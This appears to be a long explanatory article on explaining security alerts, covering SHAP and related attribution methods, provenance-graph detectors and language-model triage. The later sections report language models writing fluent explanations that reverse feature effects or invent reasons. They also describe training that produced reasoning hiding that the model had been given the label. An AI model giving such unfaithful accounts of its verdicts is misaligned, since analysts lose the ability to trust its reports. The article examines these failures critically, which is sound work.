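The three steps take the score from 0.05 to 0.90 in every order, so their averages add up to the difference, 0.225 + 0.450 + 0.175 = 0.85. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and the starting score of 0.05 is the base value. They also require that a missing feature gets no credit, and that a feature's credit never falls when a change to the model makes that feature add at least as much as before in every combination. For a given way of scoring inputs with missing features, Shapley values are the only additive attribution with all three properties.

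The three values don't show how much of the score comes from combinations. On their own, the features add 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05 to the base value, or 0.45 in total. The other 0.40 is added only when features occur together: 0.15 for U with E, 0.10 for U with R, and 0.15 for E with R. SHAP splits each joint effect equally, so the missing signature gets its own 0.10, plus 0.075 and 0.05 from its two pairs. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed how to report the pairs separately. They also gave 34 people online an example in which a fever and a cough raised disease risk by 60 points together but not alone, and asked them to divide the rise between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split.

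Many models calculate in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack, so a feature's contribution can't be added directly to the probability. *NLLog* (2026), a system for finding anomalies in logs, has a base value of −14.76 on this scale, which corresponds to a probability of about 4 in 10 million. A contribution of +3 multiplies the odds by about 20, but from that base value the probability would still be less than 1 in 100,000.

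### TreeSHAP

Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so 100 features give more than 10³⁰, too many to score. Lundberg, Erion and Lee found a shortcut for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees, a common design for malware detectors.

A tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether the script is signed, until the script reaches a leaf with an output value. To score a script with some features missing, the slow method follows the usual branch when the tested feature is known. When the feature is missing, the method follows both branches and weights their results by the share of training examples that went each way. TreeSHAP handles all combinations of known and missing features in a single pass through the tree by tracking what proportion of the combinations of each size reaches each leaf. The model's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, so a feature's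 SHAP value for the model is the sum of its SHAP values for the individual trees.

For *T* trees with at most *L* leaves and *D* levels, and *M* features, this cuts the work from the order of *TL*2^*M* to the order of *TLD*². A later algorithm, *Linear TreeShap* (2022), replaces *D*² with *D*. The original version explained one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees, ten levels and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. At that speed, explaining 1,000 alerts would take 80 seconds, but explaining all the million items a detector might score in a day would take 22 hours. It therefore makes sense to explain only the items that raise alerts.

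Methods that work with any model have to sample combinations of features instead, which is slower and adds random error. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions for one set of kidney patients. TreeSHAP has no sampling error because it calculates exact values for the chosen way of handling missing features, but that choice can still be a poor one.

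### LIME and LEMNA fit a simpler model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents a different method, LIME, designed for any classifier. LIME represents the input as readable parts, such as the words of a text, and makes copies with random selections of those parts removed. The classifier scores each copy, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model uses only a few parts, and their coefficients are the explanation.

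All eight combinations are available for the deployment script, so no sampling is needed. If each removed feature halves a copy's weight, the best linear fit gives coefficients of 0.27 for U, 0.50 for E and 0.22 for R. It predicts a score of 0.86 for the script instead of 0.90, because a linear model cannot represent the extra effect of features occurring together. A different weighting would give different coefficients. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular weighting makes the regression return the Shapley values, and their Kernel SHAP method uses it.

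Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. In the script's case, an analyst would see from the gap between 0.86 and 0.90 that features are interacting.

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, adapted the idea to neural networks that read sequences such as program code. LEMNA also removes random features and fits a simpler model, but with two changes. First, it fits a mixture of several linear models and takes the explanation from the one that best matches the classifier near the input, so that it can follow a curved boundary between the classes. Second, it limits the differences between the coefficients of neighbouring features. If β(*j*) is the coefficient of the feature in position *j*,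 then

Σ |β(*j*) − β(*j* − 1)| ≤ *S*,

where the user chooses the limit *S*. This encourages LEMNA to select neighbouring features as a group. In a review, for example, it can pick out the phrase "not worth the price" where a method that treats words separately might pick only "not".

Guo and colleagues applied LEMNA to a network that finds where functions begin in machine code. In one case, LEMNA highlighted the bytes of a standard pair of instructions that opens a function, which human experts also look for. Grouping neighbours makes sense for code because the order of the bytes has meaning. It has little value for the script's three features, because adjacent columns in a table are not necessarily related. For such features, a user can loosen the restriction by raising *S*.

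### What would have prevented the alert?

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions, such as someone refused a loan who wants to know what income would have been enough. Each explanation lists the values that led to the score, then gives other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same.

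If the deployment script had been signed, its score would have been 0.55 and there would have been no alert. In this counterfactual the score falls by 0.35, although the SHAP value of the missing signature is 0.225. The two differ because the SHAP value averages the effect of U over all the orders in which the features can be added, while the counterfactual removes U with E and R still in place. An analyst therefore can't predict the score after a change by subtracting a SHAP value from the current score.

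Two other single changes would also avoid the alert. The score would be 0.30 if the command were in plain text, and 0.60 if the script were common. Researchers usually look for the smallest change, but *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features on different scales are rarely comparable. For example, there is no natural unit for judging whether signing a script is a smaller change than running it on 300 machines instead of three. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering which features people can change. Here, the administrator can sign the script but can't make it common before deploying it.

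Counterfactuals also depend on the alert threshold, while SHAP values don't. With a threshold of 0.50, the script would still raise an alert if it were signed (a score of 0.55) or common (0.60). Only a plain-text command would prevent the alert.

The analyst can't tell from either explanation whether the script is safe. Signing a script doesn't change what it does, and an intruder with a stolen certificate could sign a malicious script and also lower its score to 0.55. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes only the system's assessment, which may not match reality. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly cautions that SHAP values can support an investigator's conclusions but can't prove malicious intent. To close the alert, the analyst still has to decode the command and find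 out who approved the deployment.

### Compared with what?

The SHAP values above are measured against a baseline, which here is a signed, common script that runs a plain-text command. Whoever sets up the explanation has to choose this baseline. If the company's usual deployment tool encodes every command, a natural choice would be a signed, common script with an encoded command, which scores 0.35.

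| Baseline | Base value | U | E | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text command | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.450 | 0.175 |
| Encoded command | 0.35 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Average over an equal mix of both | 0.20 | 0.263 | 0.225 | 0.213 |

The largest contribution falls to zero when the baseline changes, even though the model, script and score stay the same. With a mixed baseline, the missing signature contributes the most. All three rows are correct, and in each one the contributions and the base value add up to 0.90.

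In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) show the same effect with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit if the baseline sets both to 0, but the second gets all of it if the baseline sets the first to 1 and the second to 0. They conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, and that researchers should report the baseline with the result.

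In triage, the best baseline depends on what the analyst wants to find out. Comparing the script with ordinary software shows why it stands out in general. Comparing it with the company's own deployment scripts shows why it raised an alert when they didn't, which is probably more useful to an analyst who already knows that the deployment tool encodes everything. But if an attacker is imitating that tool, comparing the script with deployment scripts leaves the encoded command out of the explanation.

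### Features that occur together

We can add a fourth feature, L, for a long string of random-looking text in the command line. L is present whenever the command is encoded, but the model does not use it. SHAP can handle missing features in two ways, which give L different scores.

The interventional method fills in missing features with values from the baseline, regardless of the features that are present. Changing L never changes the score, so L gets zero and the encoded command keeps its 0.450. But the method has to score scripts that can't exist, such as one with an encoded command but no long string. This doesn't affect the explanation here, because the model ignores L. If a model used both features, its scores for impossible scripts would affect the explanation, even though its training data included no such scripts.

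The conditional method accounts for the dependence between features. If L is present, the command must be encoded, so E and L share the credit. If all the other scores stay the same, the result is 0.20 for E, 0.20 for L, 0.25 for U and 0.20 for R. A feature that the model ignores now gets as much credit as one that it uses, and the missing signature (U) is now the largest contribution. The two shares for encoding add up to only 0.40, not the original 0.450, because the method treats one signal as two features.

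Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove a general version of this for the conditional method. If *m* features carry exactly the same information and the model uses only one of them, each gets 1/*m* of the credit. They also prove that an unused feature's contribution can change sign from one dataset to another. Suppose a model uses only feature *B*, and its average score is 0.20. If items with the same value of an unused feature *A* average 0.40 in one company, *A* gets half the difference from that overall average, or +0.10. If they average 0.10 in another company, *A* gets −0.05.

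Features of Windows programs are connected in this way. For example, compressing or encrypting a program changes its byte counts, readable text and section sizes at once. Mohseni and colleagues found clear correlations between byte counts, text features and a measure of randomness in two collections of Windows programs.

They then added exact copies of features to the data for two kinds of tree ensemble, LightGBM and XGBoost. Accuracy didn't change. With one copy of each of 20 features, the originals lost 49.5% of their credit in LightGBM, almost exactly the 50% that the theory predicts. When the researchers varied the number of copies up to 100, the average loss was about 45% in LightGBM and 38% in XGBoost. In XGBoost, some groups of features lost more than 80% of their credit and others gained credit.

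The experiment supports the theory less directly than it seems to. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the results by which copies the trees split on, and trees can split on a copy only if they are trained with it. A model that splits on a copy uses it. The results therefore show that credit depends on an arbitrary choice between identical features, but they don't show that it goes to features the model ignores. Either way, an analyst who reads only the top of the list could miss a strong signal that is spread over many entries.

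TreeSHAP has two versions, an interventional one and one that uses the share of training examples in each branch. The two can disagree when features are correlated, so an explanation should include the version used to produce it. In separate tests, researchers change the input or the model to check whether an attribution matches what the model used.

### From byte counts to terms an analyst knows

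The deployment script's explanation is unusually readable because its three features already mean something to an analyst, which isn't true of many real features. For example, a file model may use a byte histogram, which counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. "Byte 141 contributed +0.04" may describe the model accurately, but it gives the analyst nothing to check.

Features from event logs have names, but these can be just as obscure. In *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*, Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues applied TreeSHAP to a model that counts Windows events. The features "queryea" and "fsctl" were among the most influential for PowerShell scripts, and the researchers cite Microsoft's technical documentation to explain them. They write that reading such explanations requires specialist knowledge, unlike looking at a highlighted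 part of a photograph, which anyone can do.

| Feature in the explanation | What it measures | What an analyst could check |
|---|---|---|
| Count of "queryea" | How often the program read extra attributes attached to files | Which files it read |
| Count of "fsctl" | How often it sent control requests to the file system | Which requests it sent |
| High-entropy section | Part of the file looks random | Whether the file is compressed or encrypted, and by what tool |
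| One entry in a byte histogram | How often one byte value occurs | Nothing, without other evidence |

Translation can also add an interpretation that isn't in the model's output. In *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (2024), a security expert commenting on a model's rules for detected malware read a high-entropy section as a sign of packed malware, meaning malware compressed or encrypted to hide its code. The feature only records that part of the file looks random, which is also true of a legitimate installer with compressed contents. A careful translation would give the measurement before its possible meaning.

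Because SHAP values can be added together, software can combine the contributions of many small features into one line for the analyst. NLLog rewrites log entries as sentences, distributes the SHAP values over them, and lists up to 15 sentences, each with an arrow showing whether it raised or lowered the score. A combined line is easier to read, but it still depends on the baseline and on how the method handled correlated features. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the most persistent obstacles to adoption include explanations that don't match the concepts security teams use, poor integration into analysts' tools, and delays during live investigations.

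*Cracking the Code of AI Decision Making* (2023) describes how CrowdStrike, an EDR vendor, explains its own models. The company has used SHAP's TreeExplainer "with great success" for tree models and chose DeepExplainer, a faster approximation, for neural networks. It reports that the methods it tried on neural networks mostly gave the same answer on whether a feature raised or lowered the score, but could give different amounts. It also found that the choice of baseline mattered, and it settled on an input of all zeros for networks that process text character by character. CrowdStrike says it checks which features matter before releasing any model, and that explanations help its staff tell customers what triggered a detection. The post gives no figures on false positives or on the time analysts save. Raff, who co-wrote the 2026 critique of SHAP, works at CrowdStrike.

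The post's example is a PowerShell script similar to the deployment script. DeepExplainer highlights the parts that raised the script's score, including a lightly disguised instruction to run a piece of text as a command. The text is encoded in base64, and CrowdStrike notes that a person still has to decode it to judge whether the script is malicious.

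## How can an alert about a chain of events be explained?

A feature list suits a single item, such as the deployment script. But many EDR alerts concern a series of actions, each of which may be ordinary. Administrators routinely open shells (programs that run typed commands), while a web server that suddenly starts one may be under an intruder's control. If both events raise alerts and the explanation gives "shell started" as the main reason for each, the analyst can't tell them apart without also knowing what started the shell and what the shell did next.

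### The same steps under two parents

A provenance graph records these connections. Its nodes are processes, files and network addresses, and its edges are the timestamped events between them. The invented example below has two small graphs. In one, an intruder has taken over nginx, a web server. In the other, the scheduling program cron runs a nightly maintenance job.

```
Intrusion
nginx --starts--> bash --reads--> /etc/passwd
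                  bash --connects to--> unknown outside address

Maintenance job
cron  --starts--> bash --reads--> /etc/passwd
                  bash --connects to--> company backup server
```

In both graphs, the shell bash starts, reads the list of user accounts and opens a network connection. The graphs differ only in the shell's parent process and the destination of the connection. A model with one yes-or-no feature for each step would therefore give both the same score and the same SHAP values. An analyst can trace the edges backwards from an alert to find how the activity began, and forwards to find what it led to.

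The parent doesn't help if an intruder runs certutil from an administrator's own session.

### NoDoze and RapSheet

Early systems used provenance graphs to rank alerts that another detector had already raised. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo et al., 2019) scored each alert by how rare its chain of events was in the company. The paper illustrates this with two alerts from a staged ransomware attack at NEC Labs America. Both reported an unusual connection to another machine on the network. Malware that an employee downloaded through a browser caused one, and a diagnostic script run by technical support caused the other. The script's chain consisted of common commands, so its alert received a lower score.

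For each event, NoDoze calculates

*M* = (times this source did this to this destination) / (times this source did this to any destination).

It counts an event at most once per machine per day, so an attacker can't make it look normal by repeating it. NoDoze then multiplies the values along the chain and subtracts the product from 1. With invented values for the two shells, and leaving out NoDoze's adjustments for individual processes and files, the calculation is:

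| | Intrusion | Maintenance job |
|---|---|---|
| Parent starts bash | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| bash reads /etc/passwd | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bash connects to the address | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.000005 | 0.36 |
| Anomaly score | 0.999995 | 0.64 |

Long chains get high anomaly scores even when every step is common. If ten events each have a value of 0.8, their product is 0.11 and the anomaly score is one minus that, or 0.89. NoDoze corrects for this with a factor that it estimates from known false alerts.

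Following one chain at a time can miss part of an attack, because an intruder may start several processes, each with its own branch of the graph. *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Hassan, Bates and Marino, 2020) describes RapSheet, a system built on Symantec's EDR product that groups alerts across branches. RapSheet finds the earliest alert in a chain and collects all the later alerts that descend from it. It then sorts the group by time and looks for the longest sequence of alerts that follows the usual order of an attack, such as running code, exploring the machine and moving to another one. That order comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the non-profit MITRE.

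RapSheet scores each alert by adding its likelihood to twice its severity, both rated from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 15 points. It then multiplies the scores in the sequence, so three alerts of 9 points in the expected order give 729, while a single one gives 9. The analyst sees the ordered list of attack steps, which also serves as the explanation.

| | NoDoze | RapSheet |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and period | 191 for five days | 34 for one week |
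| Alerts | 364 | 58,096 |
| Alerts from staged attacks | 50 | 1,104 |
| Reported reduction | 84% of false alerts | 97.8% of false groups |
| Left to review | About 50 false alerts and 50 true ones | About 15 false groups and 5 true ones |

The two percentages measure different things. RapSheet first combined its 58,096 alerts into 681 groups, of which 676 were false. The 97.8% refers to those groups. Three of the five true groups came from variations of the same exercise.

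In both tests, the researchers already knew which alerts were real and set the threshold to keep all of them. Hassan and colleagues estimated that NoDoze would save around 90 hours by removing 84% of false alerts, but they assumed 20 minutes per false alert and did not measure the time saved.

The DeepCASE system compares each security event with the events that came before it on the same machine. It groups similar sequences so that an analyst can judge many of them together.

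### What later work found

In *Carbon Filter*, Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) tested NoDoze and RapSheet on ATLASv2, a public dataset with 491 alerts, 50 of them malicious. RapSheet reached an AUC of 0.90, but NoDoze reached only 0.60, not far above chance. NoDoze learns what is normal from harmless activity, and it had four days of it here compared with ten in its original test, which may partly explain the low score. Oliver and colleagues were also comparing both systems with their own, which groups alerts by command line and reached 0.94. Adam Bates, one of the researchers on *Carbon Filter*, had also co-written the NoDoze and RapSheet papers.

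Speed was a bigger obstacle. NoDoze took about 10 seconds per alert and RapSheet took about 54 seconds. One large customer of Broadcom, the maker of the Carbon Black EDR product, received at least 38 million alerts a day. At 10 seconds each, a single machine would need about 12 years to process one day's alerts.

Another difficulty is that commercial EDR sensors record much less than the detailed logs of every read and write used in most provenance research. In *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry*, Liu, Inam and colleagues (2026) found that Carbon Black records when a process opens a file but not when it reads, writes or closes it. Suppose a process writes to file A and later reads file B, and a second process then reads file A. A detailed log shows that nothing from B could have reached the second process. An analyst with only the EDR log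 has to assume that the first process might have copied B into A, so the graph includes a false link.

Windows adds many more such links, because programs constantly exchange messages with its background services. In one staged attack campaign, a Linux server's graph had 53 edges and a Windows server's had 6,360. Liu and colleagues cut the complexity of their Windows graphs by 91% to 98% using rules based on how Windows works, such as ignoring 80 services that don't pass information between programs. RapSheet is the only other provenance system they know of that researchers have shown to be effective on EDR telemetry.

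### How KAIROS turns prediction errors into an alert

NoDoze and RapSheet need another detector to raise the alerts. *KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that works on the provenance graph itself. It is trained only on harmless activity, so it needs no examples of attacks.

KAIROS is a graph neural network, a model that describes each node partly through its neighbours. Each node is a process, file or address. KAIROS keeps a list of numbers that summarises each node's history, and updates the list after each event.

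1. **Predict the event's type.** When an event occurs between two nodes, the model uses their histories and a sample of their neighbours to assign a probability to each of nine types, such as start, read, write or send.

2. **Measure the surprise.** The prediction error is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual type. If the model gives a probability of 60% to cron starting the shell, the error is 0.5. If it gives 0.2% to nginx starting the shell, the error is 6.2.

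3. **Find suspicious nodes.** KAIROS divides time into 15-minute windows. A node is suspicious if it takes part in an event whose error is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's mean, and if it rarely appears in harmless activity.

4. **Connect the windows.** Windows that share a suspicious node form a queue. Each window's score is the average of its high errors, and KAIROS multiplies the scores in a queue. Three connected windows with scores of 6, 5 and 7 reach 210, while an isolated window with a score of 7 stays at 7. A queue above a threshold raises an alert.

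5. **Draw a summary.** KAIROS keeps the events with high errors and groups the ones that are closely connected. On one host, this reduced 115,712 edges to 26.

The model receives both ends of an event and only has to predict what happened between them, so its prediction error doesn't directly measure how rare the event is. A high error for nginx and bash doesn't prove that the server has never started a shell before, but NoDoze's counts could show that.

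Cheng and colleagues tested KAIROS mainly on simulated attacks organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. KAIROS found every attack window in all seven DARPA datasets, and 44% to 82% of the windows it flagged contained attack activity. The range rises to 67% to 100% if windows also count as correct when a process the attacker had taken over was still running. On CADETS, the host that PROVEX later used, KAIROS found all four attack windows and wrongly flagged one of 175 harmless ones.

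The summaries can help with false alarms. One summary of harmless activity from CADETS showed wget, a program that downloads files. Cheng and colleagues suggest comparing the addresses with a blocklist or asking the user about the files. On an Android device, the false alarms came from a screen-capture program absent from the training data. After retraining on the false alarms from one day, the number of windows falsely flagged on a later day fell from two to none, and KAIROS still found all six attack windows. Cheng and colleagues warn that an intruder could exploit such retraining to make an attack look normal.

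The KAIROS paper also states that administrators can easily dismiss harmless summaries, but no administrators took part in a test. The summaries are also incomplete. In another attack, KAIROS left out a browser's connections to two malicious addresses because browsers connect to outside addresses all the time.

KAIROS would also need changes to run on a product like Carbon Black. Carbon Black doesn't record four of the nine event types that KAIROS uses (read, write, send and receive).

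### Which edges are enough to reproduce the score?

A KAIROS summary contains the surprising events, but it doesn't show which earlier events led to their high errors. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds three explanation methods to identify those earlier events. After an alert, it selects up to 25 events with the highest errors in each window and up to 20 of the nodes involved in them.

The basic technique is to hide parts of the graph and run the model again. Suppose the shell's connection to the unknown address has an error of 6.0, and three earlier events might explain it. An explainer looks for a small set of edges that keeps the error near 6.0. In this invented example, its cost is the change in the error plus 0.5 for every edge kept:

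| Edges kept | Error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6.0 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| nginx starts bash; bash reads /etc/passwd | 5.9 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 |
| nginx starts bash | 5.6 | 0.4 + 0.5 = **0.9** |
| bash reads /etc/passwd | 3.1 | 2.9 + 0.5 = 3.4 |
| bash writes to a log | 0.8 | 5.2 + 0.5 = 5.7 |

The best explanation is that nginx started the shell. Real neighbourhoods have too many combinations to try one by one, so the explainers give each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights gradually. The set of weights is called a mask.

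PROVEX uses **GraphMask** for the overview of a window. For each selected event, GraphMask adjusts a mask over the edges 200 times to keep as few edges as possible while leaving the model's error unchanged. PROVEX then combines the results into one ranked list for the window.

**GNNExplainer** examines one event at a time and looks for the neighbouring edges that carry the most information about the model's prediction. PROVEX uses it to measure faithfulness.

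**VA-TGExplainer**, the variational explainer, learns a range of plausible weights for each edge instead of a single one. It draws a random value *ε* from a standard normal distribution and calculates the weight

*m* = sigmoid(*μ* + *σε*),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The explainer learns the centre *μ* and the spread *σ*. With *μ* = 2 and *σ* = 0.5, the weight is usually between 0.82 and 0.92, so the edge is clearly important. With *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 2, it usually lies between 0.12 and 0.88, so the edge's importance is uncertain. This could help when either of two edges would be enough to explain an alert. A single mask might choose one arbitrarily, and Dhanuka and Rastogi did see different starting values lead to different edges. However, the final PROVEX report leaves out the uncertainty that the explainer calculates.

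Two of the methods, VA-TGExplainer and GNNExplainer, may have a more basic problem. An event is surprising because the model gave its actual type a low probability. VA-TGExplainer's formula minimises the model's error for a target event type, and PROVEX sets GNNExplainer's target to the type that actually occurred. If both methods use that target, they select edges that make the event easier to predict, which would lower the anomaly score instead of explaining it. GraphMask avoids this problem because Dhanuka and Rastogi changed its objective to preserve the error.

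### Does PROVEX describe the model correctly?

Dhanuka and Rastogi tested PROVEX on the 6 April 2018 attack in CADETS. They report two measures of faithfulness, for GNNExplainer only. Comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's output after removing the highlighted edges, was 0.82. Sufficiency, the drop after keeping only those edges, was 0.15. For example, an original output of 0.95 would fall to 0.13 without the highlighted edges and to 0.80 with only those edges.

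The paper's good results are hard to interpret. It defines comprehensiveness as a drop in the anomaly score in one part and as a drop in the model's probability in another. If that is the probability of the actual event type, the definitions contradict each other, because a less probable event has a higher anomaly score. The paper also treats high sufficiency as good in one place and low sufficiency as good in another. It gives no comparison with randomly chosen edges.

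A simpler test is more convincing. Dhanuka and Rastogi removed individual edges that GraphMask had ranked and ran the detector again:

| Edge removed | Alert remains? | Change in anomaly score | GraphMask weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| From nginx to bash | No | −78% | 0.85 |
| From bash to /tmp/lib.so | No | −52% | 0.79 |
| From bash to 78.205.235.65:80 | No | −41% | 0.72 |
| From sshd to log | Yes | −3% | 0.12 |
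| From cron to tmp | Yes | −1% | 0.08 |

Removing edges with high weights stopped the alert, and removing edges with low weights had little effect. This is direct evidence that GraphMask found edges that KAIROS relied on. The three large drops add up to 171%, so the edges must work together, and an analyst can't read each drop as a separate share of the score. Removing an edge also removes an event that may have a high error itself, so some of the drop could come from losing that event instead of from its effect on others. The table covers only five edges from one attack.

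Dhanuka and Rastogi also write that the explanations match the known attack. Cheng and colleagues describe an attack on the same host and day in which the intruder entered through nginx and got a shell, as in PROVEX's account. But they name the malicious file as /tmp/vUgefal and mention neither /tmp/lib.so nor the address in the table. The two descriptions may cover different parts of the attack, but PROVEX includes no edge-by-edge comparison that would show whether they do.

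### Speed, trust and false alarms

The average of 3 to 5 seconds per event given in the abstract covers only VA-TGExplainer, according to the detailed timings. GraphMask takes 1 to 2 seconds and GNNExplainer 2 to 3, so using all three on one event would take 6 to 10 seconds. Explaining 25 events in a window would take about 2.5 to 4 minutes without parallel processing. One explanation took about 30 seconds because the system ran short of GPU memory and switched to the CPU. These times are reasonable for an investigation that may last hours, but too long for explaining every alert in a busy SOC.

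PROVEX's full title mentions enhancing "SOC Analyst Trust", but the study didn't measure trust. Its evidence on usefulness is feedback from peers and the researchers' own reading of the explanations for one attack. No analysts used PROVEX to investigate alerts, and the planned dashboard hadn't been built yet. Dhanuka and Rastogi acknowledge that without a user study they can't say whether investigations become faster or more accurate. An increase in trust would be good only if analysts trusted correct alerts more than false ones.

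PROVEX didn't reduce false alarms either, because it leaves the detector unchanged. It did explain at least one, a window of rare but harmless events that KAIROS flagged after the attack. The explanation highlighted somewhat unusual edges, and Dhanuka and Rastogi give the example of a maintenance process doing something atypical. They conclude that the explanation correctly reflected the model's reasoning but could make a false alarm look justified. They don't list the edges, give faithfulness scores for that window or report whether anyone recognised the alarm as false from the explanation alone.

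A faithful explanation of the alert about the nightly maintenance job might highlight cron starting the shell. An administrator who knows the schedule could close the alert at once, while an analyst at an outsourced SOC might see the same event as evidence of an attack.

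## Can a language model explain an alert and close the false ones?

An analyst who doesn't know that cron runs a nightly maintenance job needs more than a highlighted edge. A large language model, which generates text in response to a prompt, could reword another model's explanation in plain sentences, judge the alert and give reasons, or search the company's logs for evidence before judging. Rewording leaves the alert in the queue, but a model that judges alerts can also close them, and it can mistakenly close an alert about a real attack.

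Vendors already sell such tools. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, reports that four of Microsoft's AI agents for defenders are now generally available. Antipov (2026), in *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит*, reports that Microsoft's Triage Agent takes on about 80% of Defender alerts, though this figure doesn't measure the agent's accuracy.

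### Rewording another model's explanation

The deployment script's SHAP values were 0.450 for the encoded command, 0.225 for the missing signature and 0.175 for rarity. A language model might summarize them as "The script scored high mainly because it is unsigned. It also runs an encoded command and is rare." All three features raised the score, but the encoded command raised it most.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes an automatic check for such errors. A language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, using the order in which the features appear as their rank. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back for correction. For the script, it would report that the first two features are in the wrong order.

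A wrong direction is more serious than a wrong order, because it can send an analyst after evidence that counted in the script's favour. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) measured both kinds of error on data unrelated to security. Every language model stated at least 90% of the feature values correctly, but the two smallest got the direction right only 71% to 76% of the time. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support the decision, a model sometimes invented a reason. Sometimes a model's prior expectations overrode the SHAP values. That could happen with an encoded PowerShell command in a company where encoding lowers the score, because security writing usually treats such commands as suspicious.

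Such errors are easy to miss in fluent text. In a loan example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the generated explanation attributed a high risk score to the borrower's age, income and plan to fund a business venture, but all three had lowered the score. The explanation also left out the loan amount, which had raised the score. Three of its four checkable statements gave the wrong direction, yet in the paper's assessment the text "would pass casual review".

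*Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) trains language models to explain malware verdicts using SHAP values. It scores the explanations by their similarity to reference texts. This is a poor test of faithfulness because "raised the score" and "lowered the score" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word.

### How CrowdStrike trained a model to give reasons

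In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues at CrowdStrike (2026) trained a language model to write out its reasoning and then label an alert (CrowdStrike calls it a detection) benign or malicious. The alerts came from Windows machines, and analysts at a large SOC had labelled all of them. Eight weeks of alerts were used for training (388,336), the next two weeks for validation (59,162) and the week after that for testing (42,686). Splitting the data by date makes the test realistic, because a deployed model always classifies alerts newer than its training data.

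Each record describes the process that triggered the detection, its parent and its grandparent, with their command lines and file paths. It also covers how common the file is, the possible ATT&CK technique the sensor identified and how the sensor responded. Some records include notes from human analysts, and in their first prompt the researchers called notes from CrowdStrike's own threat hunters "highly valuable". Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from people who had already looked at related activity, but the researchers don't report results without the notes.

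The first of the four training stages was an automatic search for a better prompt. The researchers rejected a more accurate candidate because its fixed cut-offs led to unhelpful reasoning.

The second stage was self-training. The model wrote reasoning for difficult examples, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that ended in the right label. When the model got an example wrong, they gave its untrained version the right label and prompted it to write an analysis without revealing that it had been given the label. A larger model then discarded any analysis that revealed this.

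In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model produced 16 answers for each example. An answer received a reward of 1 if it had the right format and the right label, and 0 otherwise, regardless of the content of its reasoning.

Neither stage rewards the model for describing how it reached its label, and some of the self-training text came from a model that had already been given the answer. An analyst can still check the facts in the reasoning, but a convincing argument isn't evidence that the model reached its label that way.

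The fourth stage trained a second model, the calibrator, to judge confidence. Many classifiers provide a usable confidence through the probability they assign to the label. That doesn't work here, because once the reasoning has concluded "this is malicious", the label "malicious" is almost certain to follow, whether or not it is right. The calibrator reads the record, the reasoning and the label, and then assigns probabilities to the words "correct" and "incorrect". The probability that the label is right is

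P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(incorrect)].

For example, if the two words get probabilities of 0.60 and 0.15, the result is 0.80. An untrained calibrator gave both right and wrong labels values near 0.73, so no threshold could separate them and the system would have closed no alerts.

On the test week, each stage improved the results:

| Training so far | Accuracy | Precision, confident "benign" verdicts | Recall, confident "benign" verdicts |
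|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 66.1% | 88.7% | 39.2% |
| With self-training | 76.0% | 90.8% | 52.2% |
| With reinforcement learning | 82.6% | 90.8% | 64.8% |

Each row uses a calibrator trained for that version of the model.

Training on the SOC's own labels made a large difference. Without such training, the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66.6% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 test detections. It recognised 97.2% of the benign detections but labelled 53% of the malicious ones benign. Newer models may do better.

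### What the fall in precision means for automatic closing

At 82.6% accuracy, about one verdict in six is wrong, which is too many for closing alerts automatically. The system therefore closes only the detections it labels "benign" with high confidence. Analysts told the researchers that they would accept automatic closing if 98% of those verdicts were right. The researchers chose the lowest confidence threshold that kept 98% precision on the validation results, then applied it to the test week. They did the same for a model trained to give only a label, and repeated the process for a medium setting with a 95% target.

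| "Benign" verdicts | Precision, validation | Precision, test | Recall, validation | Recall, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only model, high setting | 98.9% | 98.3% | 7.2% | 21.8% |
| Reasoning model, high setting | 98.0% | 90.8% | 80.0% | 64.8% |
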